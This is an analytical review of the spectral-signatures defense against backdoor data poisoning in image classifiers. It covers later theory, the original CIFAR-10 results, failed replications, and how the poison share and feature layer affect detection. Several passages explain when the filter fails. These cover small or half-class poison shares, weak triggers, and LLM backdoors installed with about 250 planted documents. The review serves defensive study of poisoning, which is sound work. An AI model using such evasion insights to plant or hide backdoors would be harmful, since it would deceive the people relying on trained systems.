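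Tran and colleagues also argue that spectral signatures are a barrier to designing undetectable attacks. They say an attacker would have to show either that signatures don't exist or that training never creates them. This overstates the attacker's task, because a single trigger that a network can learn without producing a large Δ relative to σ would be enough.

### What later theory explains

Later mathematical work supports parts of the hypothesis, mostly for models much simpler than a deep network. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) split the covariance of raw inputs into variation within and between groups, much like the formula for Σ_F. They conclude that a small trigger in a small share of the data should not produce a new outlying eigenvalue, which fits the failure of the 2018 method on raw pixels.

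They also show that training can make a model sensitive to a trigger that barely affects the input covariance. In their model, the inputs are random noise and the labels are −1 and +1. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share θ of the data and changes the labels of those examples from −1 to +1. As the dataset and the number of input coordinates grow together, the weights of a linear regression develop a component along the trigger that increases with θ. With almost no regularisation, the average output for a triggered input is 2α²θ/(1 + α²θ). If the trigger is ten times the standard deviation of the noise and 1% of the data carries it, this average is 1, the attacker's label, compared with 0 without poisoning.

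Strengthening the trigger during training can weaken its effect. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) studied a broader family of linear models that includes logistic regression. As they strengthened the training trigger, the model's weights at first aligned more closely with it, but beyond a certain strength the alignment declined. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model can fit them without giving the trigger a large weight. They found the same rise and fall in attack success when they trained a residual network on two CIFAR-10 classes with a 2×2-pixel trigger, increasing the trigger's strength during training but keeping it fixed at test time.

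Linear models have no hidden layers, so they can't show how learned features separate. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, come closer by adding one trainable nonlinear feature. Their model is

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c,

where the squared term responds to inputs that lie far out along a direction u, and β controls the strength of the response. When the training data is clean, β is zero. Poisoning makes it nonzero, provided that u overlaps with the trigger, so the squared term becomes a trigger detector.

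An attacker can use a much weaker trigger when the model learns a feature that detects it. If the model's features stay fixed during training, an attacker who uses a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong to reach the same attack success rate. With the learned feature, the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong, because the required strength grows with the inverse fourth root of the poisoned share instead of the inverse square root.

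The same model illustrates how a nonlinear feature could separate the two groups. Suppose the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes and moves an input by five standard deviations along u. The feature (uᵀx)²/2 then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.7 for clean examples, and a mean of 13 for poisoned ones. Squaring increases the distance between the means from 5 clean standard deviations to almost 18.

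However, Seddik and Seddik prove nothing about the top eigenvector of the features. They also set u to the direction that overlaps most with the trigger instead of deriving it from training. When they trained all the parameters by gradient descent, the overlap reached between 60% and 95% of its maximum. This supports their simplification, but only for a model with a single nonlinear feature.

Other theory gives stronger guarantees by assuming more about the features. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, analyse a filter that uses robust covariance estimation, a way of estimating the clean covariance from partly poisoned data. They assume that clean and poisoned features both follow normal distributions and that the poisoned ones vary less. The distance they require between the means, measured relative to the clean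 spread in each direction, grows roughly with √(log(1/ε)) instead of 1/√ε. When the contamination ε falls from 10% to 1%, the required distance increases by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 3.2 in Lemma 3.1. But Wang and colleagues also assume the groups are separated, without explaining why training would separate them.

*SCRUB-FL*, by Wehbi and colleagues, still presents the amplification hypothesis as an intuition that the features of poisoned examples become more alike as the network learns to associate the trigger with the label. *FLARE* (2024) provides evidence that this does not always create a visible gap between poisoned and clean features. It compares two-dimensional maps of both groups from several layers of backdoored networks. One attack uses a patch trigger and targets every class, assigning each triggered image to a class other than its own. The two groups are distinct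 in some early and middle layers, but less so in deeper ones. When the image-warping attack WaNet targets every class in the same way, most layers show no clear separation.

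## How well did the defense work in the original experiments?

In their main experiments, Tran and colleagues ran 36 attacks on a residual network, and the filter removed 99% of the poisoned images. In 20 of the runs it removed every one. After retraining, the networks gave images containing the trigger the attacker's label about as rarely as a network trained on clean data did. These results are strong, but all the attacks were of one basic kind, on one dataset of small images, and the defender knew how many images the attacker had planted.

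### Eighteen triggers at two strengths

The network was a standard small ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections that add each block's input to its output. It had 15 such blocks. Tran and colleagues took the features from the second-to-last block, where filtering removed the most poisoned images on average.

Each attack moved images from one source class into one target class. Tran and colleagues chose four pairs of classes by hand (plane and bird, car and cat, cat and dog, horse and deer) and drew four at random (car and dog, ship and frog, truck and bird, cat and horse). The full results cover 18 triggers. Sixteen of them, two for each pair, had a random shape (pixel, X or L), position and colour. Tran and colleagues designed the other two themselves, the grey pixel on planes labelled "bird" and the brown pixel on cars labelled "cat".

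The researchers tried every trigger at poison ratios of 5% and 10%, which means adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a target class of 5,000. They tested each network on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and on the 1,000 test images of the source class with the trigger added.

### Before and after filtering

The paper's results table gives six measurements for each attack. The first two are the clean test accuracy and attack success rate of the first network, which was trained on the poisoned data. The third is the number of poisoned images that the filter missed. The fourth and fifth are the retrained network's clean test accuracy and attack success rate. The last is a baseline, the share of triggered images that a network trained only on clean data puts in the target class. Five of the rows are below.

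| Attack | Poison ratio | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane to bird | 5% | 92.27%, 92.64% | 74.2% | 57 of 250 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Plane to bird | 10% | 92.32%, 92.68% | 89.8% | 7 of 500 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Car to cat | 5% | 92.45%, 92.24% | 83.3% | 24 of 250 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Car to cat | 10% | 92.39%, 92.44% | 92.0% | 0 of 500 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
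| Dog to cat | 5% | 92.86%, 92.79% | 98.6% | 0 of 250 | 8.3% | 8.0% |

The top row shows the filter's worst result. With 250 planted planes, the budget was 375 removals from the bird class. The filter removed 193 of the planes and 182 real birds. Nearly a quarter of the planted planes stayed in the data for the second round of training, but the new network classified only 20 of the 1,000 triggered planes as birds. A network trained without the trigger made the same mistake 12 times.

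The bottom row would look like a partial failure without the baseline. The retrained network put 8.3% of the triggered images in the attacker's class, far more than in the other rows, although the filter had removed all the poison. But a network trained on clean data did the same with 8.0% of them, because it confuses some dogs with cats whether or not they carry a trigger. (The text of the paper lists this pair the other way round, as cats labelled "dog". The table gives "cat" as the target.)

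Tran and colleagues report that retraining brought the attack success rate to within 1% of the baseline. That holds for their main table, but not for one of the 36 runs in their appendix. In that run, a horse-to-deer attack with 250 poisoned images, the retrained network classified 2.6% of triggered horses as deer, against a baseline of 1.1%. The difference is 15 test images, and the filter had missed only one poisoned image, so ordinary variation between training runs is a likelier cause than a surviving backdoor.

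Filtering did not reduce average clean accuracy, which was 92.60% before and 92.69% after. In individual runs, the change ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 0.8. Average accuracy after retraining was nearly the same at the two poison ratios (92.68% and 92.70%), even though the algorithm as printed removes twice as many images at 10% as at 5%. The removed images may be of little use for training, or Tran and colleagues may have filtered only the target class in these runs, but the published tables do not show which.

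### Where the filter missed poisoned images

The filter missed poisoned images mainly in the runs where the attack had worked least well. Of the 18 runs with 250 poisoned images each, six had an attack success rate below 90% before filtering. Those six accounted for 113 of the 116 images the filter missed. In the other twelve runs, where the success rate was 95% or more, it missed three images out of 3,000.

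The runs with 500 poisoned images show the same tendency, with fewer misses. The filter missed 19 of the 9,000 poisoned images, and seven of those came from the plane-to-bird attack in the table, the only attack with a success rate below 90%. A dog-to-cat attack is a mild exception, since it succeeded on 99.0% of triggered images and the filter still missed four of its 500 poisoned images.

The amplification hypothesis would predict this pattern. A network that has only partly learned a trigger should push the poisoned images less far from the clean ones, leaving a smaller gap between the two means. The measurements for the two handmade triggers also fit the hypothesis. Relative to the spread of each class, the planes lay closer to the birds than the cars did to the cats, and the filter missed more planes than cars.

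This pattern also helped the defender. If a network struggles to learn a trigger from 250 poisoned images, it will hardly learn it from the few dozen that remain after filtering, and filtering left almost no poisoned images for the triggers that a network learns easily. The remaining images may also be poor examples for learning the trigger. They scored lowest among the poisoned images, which suggests that the first network treated them more like ordinary members of the target class than it did the rest of the poison.

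It is hard to say from these experiments how many missed images the defense can tolerate in general. The largest numbers of poisoned images left in the data were 57, 24 and 14, all from weak attacks, and none restored the backdoor. No run left a few dozen images with a strong trigger, so we can't tell whether they would have been harmless. That case matters because an attacker would want a trigger that a network learns from very few examples without moving them far from the rest of the class. Tran and colleagues did not test any attack with fewer than 250 poisoned images.

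The main table shows 16 of the 36 runs. These include the two worst results and account for 109 of the 135 images the defense missed overall, so the selection did not make the defense look better than it did across all runs.

### A second architecture

Tran and colleagues repeated the attacks with the same pairs of classes on VGG, an older type of convolutional network without shortcut connections. They report results only for the 10% ratio, because 250 poisoned images were often too few to install a backdoor.

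The filter removed all 500 poisoned images in 13 of the 18 runs and missed 47 out of 9,000 in total. Again the misses came almost entirely from weak attacks, with 44 of the 47 in the three runs where the attack's success rate was below 90%. The two handmade triggers were harder for VGG to learn than for the ResNet, with success rates of 83.5% and 82.9% compared with 89.8% and 92.0%. The filter also missed more of their images with VGG, 23 planes and 12 cars compared with seven and none with the ResNet.

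In the published table, no retrained VGG network has an attack success rate more than one percentage point above its baseline, but two of the entries are doubtful. For the plane-to-bird attack with 23 poisoned images left, the table gives 92.64% clean accuracy and a 2.0% attack success rate after retraining. For the car-to-cat attack with 12 left, it gives 92.24% and 0.2%. Both pairs of numbers are identical to those of the corresponding ResNet runs at 5%, and both accuracies are lower than those of the other 16 retrained VGG networks, which all reached at least 92.95%. The most likely explanation is a copying error. If so, the true results are unknown for the two VGG runs in which the most poison survived, which would have been the most informative about how much leftover poison a VGG network can tolerate.

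### Are 250 poisoned images enough?

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Tran and colleagues noticed that it contradicts itself about how much poisoned data its attacks need. According to its description of the threat model, 250 poisoned images, or 5% of a class, are enough to achieve both of the attacker's goals with the two handmade triggers. But according to the results section, 5% is not enough for those triggers, while 10% is.

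Both statements are still in the published version. The results section is correct about the handmade triggers by the paper's threshold of roughly 90%, because their success rates at 5% were 74.2% and 83.3%. The threshold has to be approximate even at 10%, because the grey pixel reached 89.8% there.

The paper's introduction makes the more general claim that 250 images can push attack success above 90%, which is correct. On the ResNet, attack success exceeds 90% for 12 of the 18 triggers and lies between 87% and 90% for four more. However, the threat-model section illustrates the claim with the other two, which fall further short.

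The contradiction somewhat affects how to read the defense's results. Tran and colleagues reran their experiments with other random attacks and reported similar outcomes for the runs in which the first network had learned the backdoor. By this definition, an attack with a success rate below 90% does not count as a backdoor, but a network that misclassifies three quarters of triggered planes is still a serious problem for its owner. The tables include such runs, and in those runs retraining removed the effect even though the filter had missed many poisoned images. Still, 250 images seems close to the limit of what the filter can detect for some triggers, since Hayase and colleagues later found that it stopped working against a pixel trigger at around 256.

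### How far the results reach

The defender in these experiments had information that a real one would lack. The removal budget was 1.5 times the true number of poisoned images, so it always covered all of them. A defender who expected 100 poisoned images when there were 500 would remove only 150 images from the target class, leaving at least 350 poisoned ones even if the scores were perfect. Choosing the layer that removed the most poison also required knowing which images were poisoned. Every reported filtering run used poisoned data, so the tables do not show how the procedure affects an unpoisoned dataset.

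All the poisoned images in a run came from one source class and carried the same trigger, which probably made them a compact group in feature space. Tamang instead took images from every class except the target in CIFAR-10, using a small square patch and the same number of poisoned images as in the 10% attacks, and measured an AUROC (the chance that a random poisoned example scores above a random clean one) of 0.934. Whenever the 2018 filter caught all 500 poisoned images among its 750 removals, at most 250 of the 5,000 clean images can have outscored them, so the AUROC must have been at least 0.95. Tamang also used a different network and a shorter training run, so the mixed source classes may not fully explain the lower figure.

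None of the attacks tried to evade the defense. The attacker stamps a mark on some images and mislabels them, without using the knowledge that the threat model allows. Two reviewers of the paper by Tran and colleagues asked what an attacker who knew about the filter would do. They also wanted tests on classes that contain distinct subgroups and on more than one architecture, and one of them thought one dataset was too little to support general conclusions. The published paper includes the VGG results and a set of attacks involving a merged cat-and-dog class, but no adaptive attack or second dataset. After reading the reply to the reviews, one of the two reviewers still placed the paper "just below the threshold" for acceptance, but the conference accepted it.

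The evaluation was not unusually thin for the field. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from leading conferences. About 73% of the defenses were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, an even simpler set of handwritten digits, and only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defense, so such tests were still not universal seven years after the original experiments.

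Abad and colleagues also ran spectral signatures, with its default settings, on datasets the 2018 paper did not cover. On CIFAR-100, averaged over several attacks and four architectures, the attack success rate after the defense was 41% when 0.5% of the whole dataset was poisoned, 64% at 1%, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%. Without the defense, the same attacks succeeded about 74% of the time on average across poison rates. The defense therefore gave little protection at most of these poison rates.

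Much of that failure may come from the amount of poison rather than from the dataset. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. Poisoning 0.5% of the data takes 250 images, the same number as in the lighter 2018 attacks. But if those images all receive the same wrong label, they make up a third of the images with that label, compared with a twentieth in the 2018 attacks. At 5%, poisoned images make up more than four fifths, so the clean images are the outliers. The theory behind the defense explicitly excludes this case.

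The ImageNet-1K results are even harder to interpret. After the defense, attack success was between 84% and 98%, but accuracy on clean images was at most 16%, compared with 58% to 82% for networks trained without an attack or a defense. When the data contained no poison, the defended networks averaged 0.1% accuracy, the same as random guessing among a thousand classes. A filter that merely ranked images badly would not lower accuracy this much, so something must have gone wrong in the retraining or the settings. These runs are therefore little help in judging whether poisoned ImageNet photographs leave a spectral signature.

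## How does the share of poisoned data change the outcome?

Tran and colleagues tested their filter with 250 or 500 poisoned images in a class of 5,000. Later experiments show it can fail with less poison or more. If poisoned examples make up too small a share of a class, the top singular vector v no longer points towards them. If they make up half the class, v can point straight at them, but the clean examples score just as high.

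### Why a small share is hard to find

The gap Δ between the clean and poisoned means adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ, where ε is the share of poisoned images. When ε is small, this added variance is almost proportional to ε, so halving the number of poisoned images roughly halves it, while the clean images vary as much as before. The direction of greatest total variance, v, moves away from Δ once the added variance is smaller than the clean images' largest variance in any direction.

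The measurements from 2018 give a rough idea of when this happens. With 500 planes labelled "bird", the two means were about 68 apart, and the largest variance among the clean birds was about 285. If the means stayed 68 apart, the gap between them would add a variance of about 380 with 500 planes, 210 with 250 and 110 with 125. The added variance would equal the clean birds' largest variance at about 350 planes. For cars labelled "cat", the means were further apart and the clean images varied less, so the same calculation gives about 170 cars.

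Both estimates are probably too high, because the clean images also vary along Δ, which helps make it the direction of greatest variance. But a network trained on fewer examples of a trigger may learn it less well, which would shrink Δ. The calculation therefore can't give an exact limit, though it suggests the filter could become unreliable at a few hundred images per class.

### From 500 poisoned trucks down to 62

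Hayase and colleagues found such a limit when they added a single coloured pixel to pictures of trucks and labelled them "deer". They applied the 2018 scoring rule to the deer class and removed 1.5 times as many images as they had poisoned.

| Poisoned images | Contamination | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Attack success without the defense | Attack success after filtering and retraining |
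|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.1% | 471 | 279 | 94.2% | 0.4% |
| 250 | 4.8% | 103 | 272 | 89% | 88.0% |
| 125 | 2.4% | 0 | about 187 | 62.7% | 83.4% |
| 62 | 1.2% | 0 | 93 | 33.1% | 51.9% |

With 250 trucks, the filter still did better than chance. It caught 103 of them, while removing 375 images at random would have caught about 18. But the 147 it missed were enough to install the backdoor again.

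With 125 trucks, the filter caught none, while random removal would have caught four or five. This suggests that the trucks lay close to the class mean along v, while some of the real deer lay far from it. Hayase and colleagues attribute such failures to clean features that vary much more along v than along the direction separating poisoned from clean examples.

After filtering and retraining, attack success rose from 62.7% to 83.4%. The filter had removed only clean images, so the second network trained on the same 125 trucks and fewer real deer. Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise to this loss of clean data. However, the loss raised contamination only from 2.4% to 2.5%, and each success rate comes from a single training run. When they tried a clustering-based filter on the same data, it removed 11 of the 125 trucks, but the attack still succeeded 84.2% of the time. The original 62.7%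 may therefore have been low partly by chance.

Their results for other pairs of classes also suggest that the rise was not typical. In eight of those pairs, the filter caught at most 15 of 125 poisoned images. Attack success fell by 1 to 9 percentage points in six of them and rose by half a point or less in the other two. With 125 poisoned images, the filter usually gave little or no protection, but there is no good evidence that it generally makes an attack stronger.

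Even 500 poisoned images were often too few for the filter to work. Hayase and colleagues repeated the 500-image attack on nine other pairs of classes, and filtering reduced attack success below 5% in only three. It removed 491 of the poisoned images when cats were labelled "ship", reducing attack success to 0.4%, but only 195 when cars were labelled "horse", and that attack still succeeded 93.3% of the time. Both cases had the same share of poison, so other factors must also affect the outcome. The distance between the means and the spread of the clean class presumably differ from pair to pair.

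These runs also help show how many poisoned images a defender can afford to miss, which the 2018 results left open. With 29 poisoned images left in the deer class, attack success was 0.4%. In other pairs, it was 2.0% with 31 left and 4.4% with 41. With 77 left it was 35.7%, and with 83 it was 68.2%. For this single-pixel trigger, the backdoor seems to return when between about 40 and 80 poisoned images remain.

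### Why did 250 images work in 2018?

The results at 250 images are hard to reconcile with those of Tran and colleagues, whose filter missed only 116 of 4,500 poisoned images across 18 attacks of that size. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, repeated the 2018 attacks to compare several defenses with their own, and obtained results closer to the later ones than to the 2018 ones. They used the original defense code but replaced its training procedure.

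The three sets of experiments differ in several ways.

| | Tran and colleagues | Hayase and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | Eight pairs, none of them truck to deer | Truck to deer, then nine other pairs | Seven of the 2018 pairs, plus bird to dog |
| Trigger | Pixel, X or L | One fixed pixel | Pixel, X or L |
| Source images | Poisoned images added to the dataset | Poisoned images added to the dataset | Images moved out of their own class |
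| Network | Small ResNet | ResNet modified to match the 2018 network | PreActResNet-18, a wider residual network |
| Removal budget | 1.5 times the number of poisoned images | 1.5 times the number of poisoned images | 20% of each class, or 30% for the heaviest attack |

Jin and colleagues counted an attack as successful on a test image only if the network classified the image correctly without the trigger and incorrectly with it. They considered a defense successful if the attack then succeeded on less than 1% of images. By that standard, spectral signatures succeeded in one of 24 scenarios, and in that one the attack had worked on only 1.4% of images before the defense.

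The defense reduced average attack success over the eight pairs from 42% to 29% with 250 poisoned images, from 66% to 50% with 500, and from 74% to 40% with 1,000. The larger drop with 1,000 images fits the idea that a larger share of poison leaves a clearer signature, although the budget also increased in those runs.

These failures are unlikely to be the result of removing too few images. For an attack with 250 poisoned images, 20% of the target class is 1,050 images, nearly three times as many as the 2018 rule would remove. Even with this larger removal, the success rate of the bird-to-dog attack stayed at 81.7%.

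Training length may be part of the explanation. When Jin and colleagues trained their networks for 200 passes through the data instead of 100, the number of successful defenses rose from one to nine out of 24. But Hayase and colleagues also trained for 200 passes, so short training can't explain the defense's failures in their experiments.

Another possible cause is a discrepancy in how Hayase and colleagues describe the 2018 defense. Their pseudocode subtracts the class mean before finding v, but not before scoring the features. This may only be loose notation, but if their software did the same, it could have ranked the images quite differently, because an image's score would depend on its distance along v from zero instead of from the class mean.

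The cause of the disagreement is not established, because neither later group changed these settings one at a time. A defender should not rely on the filter to catch 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, even though it did so in most of the original runs.

### When the data grows and the poison does not

An attacker may not need to poison more examples when the dataset is larger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, they planted training documents in which gibberish followed that phrase. In every model they tested, 250 documents were enough to install the backdoor, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents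 made up only 0.00016% of their training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

If an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples while the clean data grows, ε approaches zero, and so does the variance that the poison adds along Δ. If ε fell 22-fold, as in these experiments, Lemma 3.1 would require the means to be about 4.7 times as far apart.

### Why the score fails at 50%

Adding more poison makes v easier to find, but it helps the score only up to a point. The class mean lies ε‖Δ‖ from the clean mean and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the poisoned one, so it moves towards the poisoned mean as the share of poison grows.

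Suppose v points exactly along Δ, and both groups have the same variance s² in that direction. The average outlier score is then

- s² + ε²‖Δ‖² for clean examples, and
- s² + (1 − ε)²‖Δ‖² for poisoned examples.

Subtracting the clean examples' average from the poisoned examples' average leaves (1 − 2ε)‖Δ‖², where ε is the poisoned share of the data. The poisoned examples therefore have the higher average when ε is below 50%. The averages are equal at 50%, and the clean examples have the higher average above 50%.

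The toy class from the earlier sections shows the same effect. With two poisoned examples at (6, 0) and eight clean ones, each poisoned example scored 23.04 and no clean example scored above 4.84. If there are eight poisoned examples at (6, 0) instead, half the class is poisoned, the class mean moves to (3, 0), and v is still horizontal.

| Point | Examples | After centering | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
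| (−1, 0) | 2 clean | (−4, 0) | 16 |
| (6, 0) | 8 poisoned | (3, 0) | 9 |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 4 clean | (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) | 9 |
| (1, 0) | 2 clean | (−2, 0) | 4 |

Two clean examples score higher than the poison, four score the same and two score lower, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. With 24 poisoned examples, the class mean would be at (4.5, 0). The poison would then score 2.25 and every clean example at least 12.25, so the filter would remove the clean examples first.

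The two groups in the table are still easy to tell apart. After centering, all the poisoned examples have a horizontal coordinate of 3, and all the clean ones have a negative coordinate. Squaring discards the sign, but even if the defender kept it, they would see two groups of equal size and would need other evidence to decide which one to remove.

The variance that the gap adds along Δ is also largest at 50% contamination, because ε(1 − ε) peaks when ε is 1/2. The filter can therefore find the right direction more easily than at any other share of poison, but still rank the examples no better than chance.

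### The collapse on CIFAR-10

Tamang reached this limit in experiments published in September 2026, using CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays labeled normal or pneumonia. As the dataset poison rate rose from 1% to 5% to 10%, the AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.811 to 0.545 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.986 to 0.940 to 0.894 on PneumoniaMNIST.

The same poison rates produce different levels of contamination in the two datasets. Before the attack, the target class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10 but about 26% of PneumoniaMNIST, so the PneumoniaMNIST class has more clean examples to dilute the poison. The table lists the results in order of contamination, and its last column gives a correction calculated from the published figures.

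| Dataset and poison rate | Contamination | Attack success | Published AUROC | Estimated AUROC within the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST, 1% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9.1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 0.97 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 5% | 16.2% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 1.00 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 10% | 28.0% | 100.0% | 0.894 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33.3% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 0.94 |
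| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50.0% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0.58 |

The correction is needed because Tamang converts each score to a percentile rank within its class and then appears to compare the ranks across all classes. This lowers the AUROC even when the filter works perfectly. Suppose half the target class is poisoned and every poisoned image scores higher than every clean one. The poisoned images then have ranks between 0.5 and 1, but so does the top half of every other class, which contains only clean images. On CIFAR-10, a perfect ranking of the target class would therefore give an AUROC of only 0.78 at a 10% poison rate, 0.85 at 5% and 0.96 at 1%.

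One PneumoniaMNIST run supports this reading. Its published AUROC is 0.941, which is also the highest value a perfect ranking could reach in that run. The highest-scoring tenth of its target class, 145 of 1,449 images, are all poisoned.

The corrected figures lead to a different conclusion when the poisoned share is below 50%. In the published figures, the filter appears to get steadily worse as the poison rate rises from 1% to 5%, but most of that decline comes from the way the ranks are combined. The score still separates poisoned images from clean ones well when a third of the images in the target class are poisoned. The correction also raises the result for CIFAR-10 at 1% to 0.97, which is within the range of the successful 2018 runs.

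Detection still collapses at 50% poisoning after the correction, with an AUROC of 0.58. The derivation predicts 0.5 for two groups with the same spread, and a modest difference in spread could account for the gap. The attack worked almost perfectly, so there was a backdoor to detect despite the low score.

The derivation above predicts the collapse of the spectral score, which Tamang calls unexplained. Tamang calculates the 50% contamination and uses it to explain why a second detector failed in the same runs. That detector flags the smaller of a class's two clusters only if that cluster contains at most 35% of the class. It caught 96.0% of the poisoned images at 33% contamination and none at 50%.

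An attack with a 10% poison rate would be easy to notice in other ways. In the CIFAR-10 runs, it increases the target class, "airplane", from 5,000 to 10,000 images while the other classes shrink, and half the images labeled "airplane" show something else. A defender would notice the problem by counting the labels or looking at a few dozen of those images.

### Comparing poison rates between papers

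These results are comparable only when their poison rates are on the same scale. The conversion formula given earlier, ε = p / (q + p), applies if an attacker adds examples to the target class or moves them there from other classes. Contamination reaches 50% when the poison rate p equals q, the share of the dataset that is clean examples of the target class. If all the poison goes into one class of a balanced dataset with K classes, that happens when p is about 1/K, which is 10% of the data for CIFAR-10, 1% for CIFAR-100 and 0.1% for ImageNet-1K.

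The formula is different for clean-label attacks that alter examples already in the target class. These attacks do not enlarge the class, so its poisoned fraction is the poisoned share of the dataset (p) divided by the class's share. Altering 1% of CIFAR-10 this way poisons 10% of the target class, compared with 9.1% when the poisoned images come from outside the class.

Researchers can also change the share of poisoned data when they set up a test of the defense. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes a clean-label attack on spiking neural networks, which process data as brief pulses instead of continuous values. In one experiment on N-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits recorded with a motion-sensitive camera, an attack rate of 10% produced 592 poisoned examples. The test of the filters used all 592 but only 3,000 clean examples, which raised the poisoned share to about 16.5%.

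| Source | Reported rate | What it is a share of | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | 10% | Clean images in the target class | 9.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | 20% | Images in the source class, which is as large as the target class | 16.7% |
| Tamang, CIFAR-10 | 10% | All training images | 50% |
| *Temporal Poisoning*, N-MNIST | 10% | Examples in the target class | 16.5% in the test of the filters |

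For the same features, raising contamination from 10% to 16.5% increases the variance the poison adds along Δ by about half. The filter in the N-MNIST test therefore had a stronger signal than a defender would have had with the full training set.

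## Which layer's features should be used?

The distance between poisoned and clean examples depends on the layer as well as the amount of poison. Tran and colleagues chose the second-to-last residual block by counting the poisoned images the filter removed, which a real defender can't do. They report that the filter also worked on many other later layers, but give no figures for them.

### Why raw pixels fail

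Tran and colleagues compared projection onto the top singular vector with the two simpler scores, vector length and projection onto a random direction, on both raw pixels and features. Only projecting the features onto their top singular vector clearly separated the 500 poisoned images from the 5,000 clean ones.

The pixel version failed even without data augmentation, the random flips and shifts that training code applies to images. Augmentation moves the trigger around the picture, so the pixel version should have been most likely to work without it.

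A rough calculation shows how weak the signal is. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, each has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so their variances add up to about 190. Changing one pixel alters three values by at most 1 each, which moves the mean of the poisoned images by at most √3. If one image in eleven is poisoned, the pixel therefore adds a variance of at most 0.25. Any direction that accounts for more than about 0.13% of the clean variance exceeds this, and overall brightness alone must account for far more. Planes also differ from birds in the rest of the picture, but evidently not by enough to make the poisoned images detectable.

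Better statistical methods do not make the poisoned images detectable from their pixels either. Hayase and colleagues made similar plots for a harder attack, with 125 poisoned images divided among three single-pixel triggers. They also tried whitening, which rescales the data so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. Along the top direction, the whitened pixels reached only about 4, roughly what 5,000 clean images would produce by chance. The whitened features reached about 15, and the poisoned images were separated from the rest.

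### Early layers and late layers

The early layers of an image classifier respond mostly to edges and colours, so a grey pixel is still a small local change there. At the end of the network, training pushes the network to give every image labelled "bird" the same answer, so the poisoned planes and the real birds may have similar features. The best layer should therefore be late in the network but not at the very end.

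In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) averaged the features of clean target-class images at each layer and measured how closely the features of other images pointed in the same direction. The gap in this similarity between clean and triggered images generally widened with depth, peaked in the second half of the network and then narrowed.

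They also used this similarity to flag triggered test images, measuring it at one layer at a time in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share they caught for the attacks WaNet, which warps images, and IAD, which generates a different trigger for each image. At every layer, they wrongly flagged less than 2.5% of clean images.

| Layer | WaNet images caught | IAD images caught |
|---|---|---|
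| 1 to 6 | 0.1% or less | 6% to 79% |
| 7 | 68.8% | 88.8% |
| 8 | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 9 | 59.8% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 2.4% |

A ResNet-18 has eight residual blocks between its first convolution and its output layer. If the ten layers are these blocks plus the first convolution and the output, layer 8 is the second-to-last block, the position Tran and colleagues chose in their network. Using features from the next block lowers detection of WaNet by more than a third, and the output layer's features are nearly useless for detecting either attack.

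The best layer depends on the network and dataset. Jebreel and colleagues also tested activation clustering, a defense that splits the features of a class into two clusters and treats one as suspicious. They tested it against a small patch trigger, using features from just before the classifier. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it caught 99.5% of triggered images but also flagged 31% of clean ones. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, it caught 0.3% with MobileNetV2. With the layers that their own method selected, it caught 96.3%.

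These experiments used trusted clean images to screen new inputs, and none used the spectral score. A difference in direction helps that score only if the distance between the groups is also large compared with the spread within the class. The results are good evidence that the choice of layer can decide whether a feature-based defense works, but weaker evidence about which layer suits the spectral signatures defense.

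Later evaluations of spectral signatures do not always use the layer used in 2018. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), which covers several attacks on the same dataset, applied the filter to last-layer activations and removed 15% of the data. The filter was the best existing defense overall on CIFAR-10 but failed on GTSRB. The choice of layer could partly explain the failure, given what happened to activation clustering there. But GTSRB's classes average only about 900 training images, so the contamination rate may also have been higher.

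Hayase and colleagues suspected that the choice of layer was the problem when all the defenses they tested failed on the same attack. In one case, they labelled 125 dog images as "cat" and divided them among three pixel triggers. The 2018 filter removed six of the poisoned images, activation clustering removed two, and their own method, SPECTRE, removed one. They suggest that clean and poisoned features may have merged before the second-to-last block. Repeating the analysis at an earlier layer would test this, but they left that for future research.

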